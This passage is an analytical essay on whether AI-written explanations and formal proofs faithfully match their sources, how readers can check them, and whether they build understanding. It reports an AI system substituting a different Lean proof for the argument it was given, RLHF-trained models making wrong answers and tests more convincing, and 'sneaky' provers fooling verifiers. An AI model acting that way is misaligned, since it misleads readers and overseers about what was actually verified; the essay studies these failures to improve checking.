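GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof of a correct statement and asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the statement's left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the original expression is 1. Astra produced a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw the wrong proof next to the successful check would have had good reason to believe both.

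Given a correct proof of another theorem, Astra returned a different correct proof. In both cases, Astra produced code that proved the theorem, which a program could verify, but it didn't preserve the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared two estimates in OpenAI's paper with the closest ones in its code. One concerns an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known function on a torus and N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that a function G, or any of its derivatives up to order r, reaches. The paper has

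‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

while the code has

‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K don't depend on F. The code therefore needs information about one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. Up to constant factors, the paper's argument works like this:

1. F is a sum of waves. If its first m + 4 derivatives are bounded, a wave of frequency k has size at most 1/kᵐ⁺⁴.
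2. Taking m derivatives multiplies that size by kᵐ, and solving the equation can multiply it by another k. This leaves 1/k³.
3. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k. Together they contribute k × 1/k³, or 1/k².
4. The sum of 1/k² over all frequencies is finite, so φ and its derivatives are bounded.

With only three extra derivatives, the waves near frequency k would contribute 1/k, and the sum would be infinite. Four is therefore the smallest whole number for which this argument works. The Lean proof uses five, one more than necessary, so its sum converges.

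This mismatch probably does not affect the main theorem. The functions in the proof are infinitely smooth, so they always have a fifth derivative, and Lean accepted the whole proof with the weaker estimate. But a mathematician who wanted to apply the paper's estimate to a less smooth function could not cite the code as support and would have to check the four steps herself.

The other mismatch goes deeper because the argument changes too. In a lemma showing that two solutions of the equations must be identical, the paper limits the effect of pressure on the difference between them, within a region of size R. Let B measure the size of that difference and A the size of its gradient. The paper's limit is

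(C/R)[(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

and the limit in the code is

C[(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The final terms agree once the paper's 1/R is multiplied in. The other terms don't, because A appears only in the code. The paper relies on a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The code applies those operators to a different part of the expression, where a simpler version of the theorem is enough, but this step brings in the gradient. An inequality in the paper bounds B in terms of A, but it doesn't work in reverse, so it can't be used to remove A and recover the paper's bound.

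The simpler theorem may have been easier to prove in Lean, which can't accept a reference to a textbook in place of a proof. Bastounis and colleagues explain such changes more generally. The AI system drafts code using the paper as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop rewards the system for keeping the paper's argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the system has to abandon it to succeed, so the loop can hide the errors that readers hope a formal check will reveal.

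According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That may well be true, but it supports the criticism, because Lean has checked only one of them. In its notes, OpenAI describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for the two estimates as the paper states them.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They give two chosen examples of mismatches from a 166-page manuscript, which can't show how much of the paper differs from the code. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, and its output matched their findings, but their prompts had already included what they suspected. Their own comparison of the formulas is much stronger evidence than Astra's output. They expect further mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler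 equations, but they have only examined it preliminarily.

They also argue that no general method can solve the problem. Translating prose faithfully requires resolving its ambiguities, and they prove that this is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No computer program can solve the halting problem for every case. The theorem only rules out a method guaranteed to work on every text. A careful team could still match a particular paper to its code, just as programmers routinely show that particular programs stop.

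Writing the explanation directly from the Lean code would avoid having two separate proofs. People have done this with the Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would still have to establish that the prose matches the code.

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) sensibly conclude that, in AI-assisted research generally, a formal proof doesn't support claims made only in the prose. They propose grading verification and exposition separately. A result could then receive the highest grade for verification even if an AI system wrote the explanation and people reviewed it only briefly at the end.

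Readers of OpenAI's paper can therefore rely on the main theorem much more than on the pages that lead up to it. Each lemma in those pages needs the same scrutiny as one in any other unrefereed manuscript.

### People distort results too

Human summaries also lose important details, as some of the sources on AI errors show. Bastounis and colleagues write in their abstract that OpenAI's formal proof "does not correspond" to the written one. This is accurate by their strict standard, which requires a faithful translation to match throughout. But someone who read only the abstract could easily imagine two unrelated proofs, when the body of the paper demonstrates two differing estimates. Hindustan Times repeated the general conclusion without mentioning how many mismatches the study had examined.

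First Proof's press release has a similar problem. It lists "open-weight systems are far behind" as a key finding, but the test included only one open-weight system, meaning one whose underlying model anyone can download. That system, Humanize, was built on the model Kimi K3 and solved none of the problems, but another team might have got better results from the same model.

The release also states that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, two more than in the previous round. The earlier verdicts give it six passes, which would make the increase three, but someone who read only the release would not know about the discrepancy. First Proof may have credited ProofCouncil with a problem it couldn't attempt because of a technical fault, since Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would probably have solved that one.

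A flawed proof can convince even specialists. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to great applause in 1993, but a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to repair, according to Live Science.

These examples show that perfect faithfulness is the wrong standard for AI systems, but they don't show whether AI systems or people make more errors. First Proof's human contributors had an advantage over the AI systems because an expert first reviewed their solutions, and some contributors revised theirs. The referees then graded only the AI solutions. On the computability problem, they judged the exposition in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to be perhaps slightly better than in a typical human one, despite its poor citations.

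### How errors add up

Results often reach people through several layers of explanation. Someone might turn Lean code into a thousand-page exposition, the exposition into a short guide, and the guide into a news article. If each layer keeps 97% of the claims it receives intact, the share that survives all three is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.91

Out of 100 claims, 97 are still correct after the first layer, about 94 after the second and about 91 after the third. A reader of the last layer sees no sign of which claims, about nine in all, are wrong.

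The effect is much larger for a conclusion that depends on many claims. If it depends on 20 claims and errors occur at random, the chance that all 20 are still intact after one layer is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. After three layers it is about 16%. This is one reason a summary that is nearly always right can still be a poor basis for further research.

Real errors aren't random, which can make matters better or worse. A later writer may notice that a false statement contradicts the next paragraph and correct it. But a writer who works only from a summary can't restore a condition missing from it, because nothing in the summary shows that the condition existed. Overgeneralisation is therefore especially likely to persist. If each layer had a 26% chance of broadening a finding, the lowest rate reported for the three models above, about 41% of findings would keep their original scope after three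 layers.

An AI system could instead write the long exposition, the short guide and the news article each directly from the original, so that a mistake in one would not carry over to the next. Under the same assumption, every version would keep 97% of its claims intact. A journalist can't read a million lines of code before writing an article, but an AI system might be able to go back to the relevant parts each time. However, an accurate short summary may be harder to write from the code than from a good exposition, in which case the intermediate layer could be worth the errors it adds.

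## How can a reader check an explanation without reading the original?

If a reader has to compare an explanation with its source line by line, she might as well have read the source. Suppose the original takes s hours to study, the explanation takes e hours to read, and checking the explanation takes c hours. She saves time only if

e + c < s

If the original takes ten hours to study and the explanation takes two, checking the explanation must take less than eight hours to save the reader time. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites research on auditing AI systems for the claim that checking must take much less effort than producing the text. That is a poor standard for AI-written explanations, because they take almost no effort to produce. The effort of checking should instead be compared with the effort of studying the original, since that is what the reader would otherwise have to do.

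Readers can also share a check. If N of them rely on the same one, the condition becomes

e + c/N < s

so when 20 people share a 40-hour check, it costs each of them two hours, and each spends four hours in total instead of ten. The checker has to publish what she checked, and the others have to trust her. A program can recheck a rewritten formal proof in full, but no program can do the same for prose.

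### Matching claims to their sources

The most direct method is to tie every claim to a passage, a dataset or a formal lemma and test whether the source supports it. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, includes instructions for an AI checker that a person could follow too:

1. Split the claim into separate factual statements, keeping its numbers, comparisons, causes, conditions and qualifiers.
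2. Look for direct support for each statement in the cited sources, without using outside knowledge.
3. If the claim cites several sources, judge what they support together.

One example is the claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. A source that gives only the launch date supports only the first half. An article that covers only the company's products supports neither half, even though it is about the right company.

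In mathematics, a reader can sometimes check an explanation without following the proof. For example, a reader can see from the formulas alone that the estimates in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and Lean code don't match.

A reader checking a citation needs to confirm that the cited page supports the claim, not just that it is relevant. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested reports by 14 AI models. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, the share of its citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17%. Its links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who checked only those two things would have missed the drop.

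These rates don't show how many claims were false, because an AI judge counted a claim as a failure if the source didn't mention it or the judge was unsure. The researchers also treated each citation as support for all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, though it may have been meant for only some of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another evaluation, which found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

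Finding the right passage takes time. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tells its human checkers to search for paraphrases, since the writer may have reworded the source, and to look for citations in neighbouring sentences. At ten minutes a claim, checking an explanation with 200 claims would take about 33 hours, which could easily be longer than it takes to study a short paper. An AI system could remove much of that work by giving the exact passage or lemma name with each claim.

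The source may also be wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. Even if every claim is well supported, the conclusion may not follow from those claims.

### Checking a random sample

A reader who can't check every claim can check some at random. If a share p of the claims are wrong, the chance that a sample of n claims contains no errors is about

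(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of claims are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of containing no errors. A reader who checks 300 claims and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, if she checks n claims and finds no errors, the limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If she finds one error in 300 claims, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

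The sample size needed for a given limit hardly depends on the length of the text, so sampling helps most with long texts. Checking 300 claims at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, or just over six working days. That would be pointless for a 20-page paper, but a specialist would need about three months to read Naskręcki's account of the Riemann proof. A claim about Lean code may take more than ten minutes to check.

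Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for those effects. Similarly, if a checker notices only half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%.

An explanation with few errors can still be wrong about its main conclusion. Suppose a text has 10,000 claims, and the only false one is the one on which the main conclusion depends. A random sample of 300 claims has a 3% chance of including it. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* (2026), a paper on liver cancer, makes the general point that a small sample will usually contain no examples of something rare, even if it exists. An explainer with its own aims could exploit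 this by misstating only the claim that matters. It therefore makes sense to first check every claim that the main conclusion depends on, and sample only the rest.

Sampling claims from an explanation also misses what the explanation leaves out. Someone who checks a summary of the blood-pressure trial sentence by sentence may never learn that all the patients were men over 60. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omitted steps were the errors people had most trouble detecting in an AI model's reasoning, and suggests that people assumed the missing steps were too obvious to mention. A checker can look for omissions by picking conditions and warnings at random from the original and seeing whether the explanation keeps them. The checker then has to judge whether each missing condition matters, which takes more expertise than matching sentences.

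### Testing an explanation by using it

A reader can also test an explanation by using it to solve new problems or predict the results of experiments. For example, an explanation of momentum might leave out the restriction to quadratic functions. A reader who uses it to predict how the method will do on Hernanz's function, and then runs the method, will discover the omission without opening the original paper.

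But the reader would have to try a function of the right kind, and the explanation gives her no reason to. Somebody who knows the original could write better test problems for many readers to use. For an experimental result, a researcher could hold back some of the data and ask readers to predict it.

A second AI model can act as the test reader and answer hundreds of questions cheaply. The model may have learned the result in training, so the tester should also ask it the same questions without giving it the explanation. Only the improvement between the two scores is evidence that the explanation helped. The tester can also delete a key step from the explanation. If the model does just as well without that step, the questions don't test it.

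### Comparing independent explanations

If two AI systems explain a result separately and their accounts conflict, at least one is probably wrong, and the reader can check just that part of the original. Another AI system could list the conflicts, so the reader wouldn't have to study both accounts in full. There is some evidence that this helps people. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others, cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers, right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones.

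Agreement between two explanations is weaker evidence that both are right than conflict is that one of them is wrong. Suppose each explanation has a 10% chance of leaving out an important condition. If the omissions are independent, both explanations will leave it out 1% of the time. If the omissions have the same cause, such as a misleading sentence in the original, both could leave it out as much as 10% of the time.

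AI systems can share a weakness. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. The red herring reduced the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the responses stayed coherent and consistent. A reader who compared several responses could have found them agreeing on the same mistake.

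Comparing explanations of the same result is more informative if the explainers have little in common, for example a person and models from two different companies, and each works from the original.

### Asking another system to find faults

An AI critic can reduce the number of claims a person has to check. Suppose ten of an explanation's 1,000 claims are wrong. A critic that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims would leave the reader with about 58 claims to check. At ten minutes each, this would take about ten hours, instead of 167 for all 1,000, but the reader would still miss two errors.

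The critic may also accept a wrong claim because it comes with a plausible explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of answers that were sometimes wrong. When a plausible explanation came with the answer, the judges rejected fewer wrong answers, and their rejection rate for correct answers also fell by about 11 percentage points. The explanations mainly made the judges more lenient and didn't clearly improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were almost as strict with explanations as without them, so the choice of critic matters. It may also help to have the critic compare each claim with the source before it sees the argument for the claim.

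People have a similar problem. Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics questions along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Different groups saw different kinds of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
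| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results support this only weakly. Each group had about 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, amounts to about seven answers and could easily be chance. People who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall. Those who saw the summary also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, though the differences were smaller. Asking a critic to argue against an explanation is still an easy precaution, especially if the critic has to point to a passage that the reader can look up.

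### Training models to write checkable text

The methods so far take the explanation as it is. Developers could also train models to write explanations that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct.
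2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In its helpful role, it gets a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it gets a reward for wrong solutions that do.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the next round begins.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Meanwhile, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible.

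But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports success rates of 60% and 80%, respectively. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a "translator", rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. Their version of the older method got only 22.3%, far below the 60% in the original experiment, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

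They also define "faithful" more narrowly than a reader needs, counting a translation as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, even by a different argument. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and code would pass a test like that.

Both methods need problems with known answers for training, which new research doesn't provide. The skill might transfer to unsolved problems, but neither experiment tested this. Kirchner and colleagues provide some support for using a weaker AI model as a test reader, since solutions that were easier for the small verifier to check were also easier for people. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one the same size as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow.

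### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

Human approval is easier to collect than answer keys, and developers often use it to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people will like, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing. The models in the study answered questions about long stories or wrote computer programs.

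The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers about the stories before the training and 65.1% afterward. With a different reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more believable evidence, and their wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, so a reader who checks an explanation on a few easy problems could be fooled in the same way.

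In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with this experiment. Their longer post, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, explains that the model received only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000, which was usually too little to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded convincing.

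Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer main model and let it reason before answering, and its accuracy then rose during training. They repeated only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they haven't shown that these flaws caused the entire original effect. In the programming task, only about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the researchers would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect there.

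Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long texts either. The original paper didn't mention this choice, and withholding the story makes the experiment poor evidence about standard training. But the reward model was in a similar position to someone who rates explanations without looking at the originals. The human evaluators had the story but only three minutes, enough to read about 700 words, or roughly a fifth of it, at Brysbaert's average speed.

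*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but in a simulated marketplace it also led to more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, but accepted the most wrong answers after reading them. Developers who train models on readers' ratings should therefore give raters the source passages and enough time to check the explanations against them.

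## Does reading an AI explanation leave a person with understanding?

A reader can check every claim in an explanation, find no errors and still not understand the result. She might be able to repeat the claims without knowing why they hold. Understanding a result here means being able to explain why it is true, use it in a new case and recognise where it stops being true. Each of these abilities is a matter of degree and can be tested.

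Kambhamettu and colleagues give the example of the theorem that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The key to the proof is that the product of the inner factors, (n + 1)(n + 2), is 2 more than the product of the outer factors, n(n + 3).

- **Explain it without notes:** the reader closes the page and reconstructs that argument.
- **Apply it to a new case:** she works out what to add to n(n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) to get a square. If the outer product is p, the inner one is now p + 8, and p(p + 8) + 16 = (p + 4)², so the answer is 16.
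- **Spot a false variant:** she hears that the product of four consecutive even numbers, plus 1, is always a square. But 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 + 1 is 385, which isn't a square. Adding 16 instead gives 400, or 20².

Someone who only remembered "multiply four numbers and add 1" would probably accept the false variant. She could pass the first test by memorising the argument, but the other two are harder to fake. Somebody who already understands the result has to write the questions, though, and for a proof like Alpöge's there may be nobody who can.

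People also have to take the tests without AI, which is hard to enforce. In a pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### A talk as a test

Tao's rule of thumb is a test of this kind. He says that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work.

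In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu recalls a Stanford symposium in May 2026 where Tao described a hypothetical verified proof that no expert can give a talk on or answer questions about. Answering questions is probably a better test of understanding than giving a talk, because a speaker can memorise a talk or read out AI-written notes, but a specialist in the audience can ask what happens if one of the theorem's conditions is dropped.

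Talks take up experts' time, however. If each of OpenAI's 722 October papers required a one-hour talk to five specialists, the audiences would spend 3,610 hours listening, or about 90 working weeks. A good talk also shows only that the speaker understands the result, so readers of the paper need their own tests.

### Learning from AI explanations

People can learn from explanations that AI systems write. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or none. The ChatGPT group had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for the group without help, though doing better than no help is a weak test. The experiment didn't show a clear difference between ChatGPT's help and the tutors'.

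Kestin and colleagues ran a randomised trial in an undergraduate physics course, comparing an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students solve and discuss problems instead of just listening. Students learned more in less time with the AI tutor, according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. But a tutor can respond to a student's mistakes, which a written explanation can't.

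Reviews of many studies also find benefits on average. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that associate language models with better achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 participants, and found an average effect size of 0.53. The results varied so much that the effect in a new trial could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.81, a large harm, to 1.88, a very large benefit. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. An average like this is little help in predicting whether a particular explanation will work.

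Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. They concluded that people who learned about a topic from AI summaries risked developing shallower knowledge than people who used a web search, even when both saw the same core facts. They attribute the difference to the work of finding and combining sources, which a summary does for the reader.

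In one of the experiments, 1,501 people judged advice that participants had written, without knowing how the writers had researched it. They found the advice from AI users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). But the quality of advice is only an indirect measure of what its writer understands. The writers were also paid the same however good their advice was, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. They therefore had much less reason to think about what they read than a mathematician who needs a theorem for her own proof.

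### When AI supplies the answer

The clearest evidence of harm comes from experiments that let people get answers from an AI system instead of working them out. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and a third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

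During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. GPT Tutor's hints prevented most of the harm, but the group's improvement in practice left no clear benefit in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the textbook group was learning least.

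Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect in adults solving fraction problems. In their second experiment, 585 people took a short pretest and then solved 11 problems. Some people had access to GPT-5 and others didn't. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had been given AI access solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others, an effect size of 0.20.

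Results varied with how people used the AI. About 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had access. The few who had access but didn't use it solved 89%. People chose how to use the AI, so the differences may partly reflect ability or motivation. The groups' pretest scores were similar, but the pretest had only three easy problems.

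An earlier experiment in the same paper found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but it had a flaw that shows how AI can hide a lack of understanding. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying answers from GPT-5. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of 191 in the group with it.

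Making AI help easier to get may leave people with less understanding. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it.

Shen and Tamkin's main experiment is closer to a researcher's situation, because it tested experienced people on unfamiliar material. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask GPT-4o for explanations or for complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to explain concepts, read code and find mistakes in it.

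The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15%, though Shen and Tamkin describe it as 17%. The gap was largest on the questions about finding mistakes, which resemble the false-variant test. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

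The researchers watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
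| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, and the other 12 about 33%. Since 69% is close to the average without AI, people could apparently use AI without learning less. The best group differed from the first group mainly in asking follow-up questions, which took about four and a half minutes longer. But the best group had only two members, and better programmers may ask better questions. To find out whether the approach itself helps, researchers would have to assign people to these approaches at random.

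These differences are hard to see outside an experiment. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one used it to practise and the other used it to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, and linked them to the entrants of two major contests that ban AI and supervise people in person. The results suggest that the contests' qualification rounds select people who learned with AI's help and exclude those who let it replace practice. The study was observational, so other differences between the users could explain some of this pattern.

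### Why easy reading can mislead

People are often poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Their experiment also suggests a simple remedy, since a reader who tries to write out a proof's main argument will quickly discover what she is missing.

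Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI tools could create similar "illusions of understanding" in science, in which researchers think they understand more than they do. Their paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, but some experiments are consistent with it. Yue Guo and colleagues found that readers gave AI-written plain-language summaries good ratings but understood them less well than summaries written by people. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

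The illusion isn't inevitable. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than the AI users reported, and they had in fact learned more. But both groups found the quiz about equally difficult, so the AI users don't seem to have noticed how much less they knew.

A text can also mislead by hiding where its author struggled. Tao distinguishes two kinds of friction in mathematical writing. Typos, awkward phrasing and disorganisation are artificial friction, and removing them helps everyone. Natural friction, such as a change of notation or a paragraph the author has clearly rewritten several times, comes from the difficulty of the mathematics itself. If an AI system removes that too, readers no longer know where to slow down.

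This is compatible with Olah and Carter's aim of reducing readers' effort if an author removes the effort that teaches nothing and clearly marks the step that deserves more time. Tao doesn't test his argument, and the programming experiment supports it only indirectly, since those errors came from doing a task instead of reading about one. A direct test would give two groups the same AI explanation, with the hard step marked for only one group, and compare how well they handle false variants afterward.

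Such a test should also record how long people take. Suppose 80 of 100 readers pass after ten hours with a paper, while 40 of 100 pass after one hour with an AI explanation. Readers then spend 12.5 hours on the paper for each person who understands the result, but only 2.5 hours on the explanation. The explanation could easily be the better choice if the 60 readers who failed know they need to go back to the paper. Without a test, they may build on a result they don't understand.

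Students gain less from saving time, because doing the work trains them. Tao would tightly restrict AI in training young mathematicians, since "the goal of training a mathematician is not achieved by producing correct homework."

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

All of these experiments used material that people already understood. The most direct evidence that people can learn new ideas from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

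AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Among the lists that satisfied this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most of the entries zero. They treated each v as a possible concept that could explain AlphaZero's choice.

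The researchers tried to teach each of these concepts to a weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it, and discarded the 97.6% that weren't useful for teaching. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts didn't seem specific to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones, which left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these scores:

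| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king so much that, in one variation, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea, but Schut and colleagues think combining it with such a long-term queen sacrifice may be new. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before studying them, and afterward found two of four in new puzzles.

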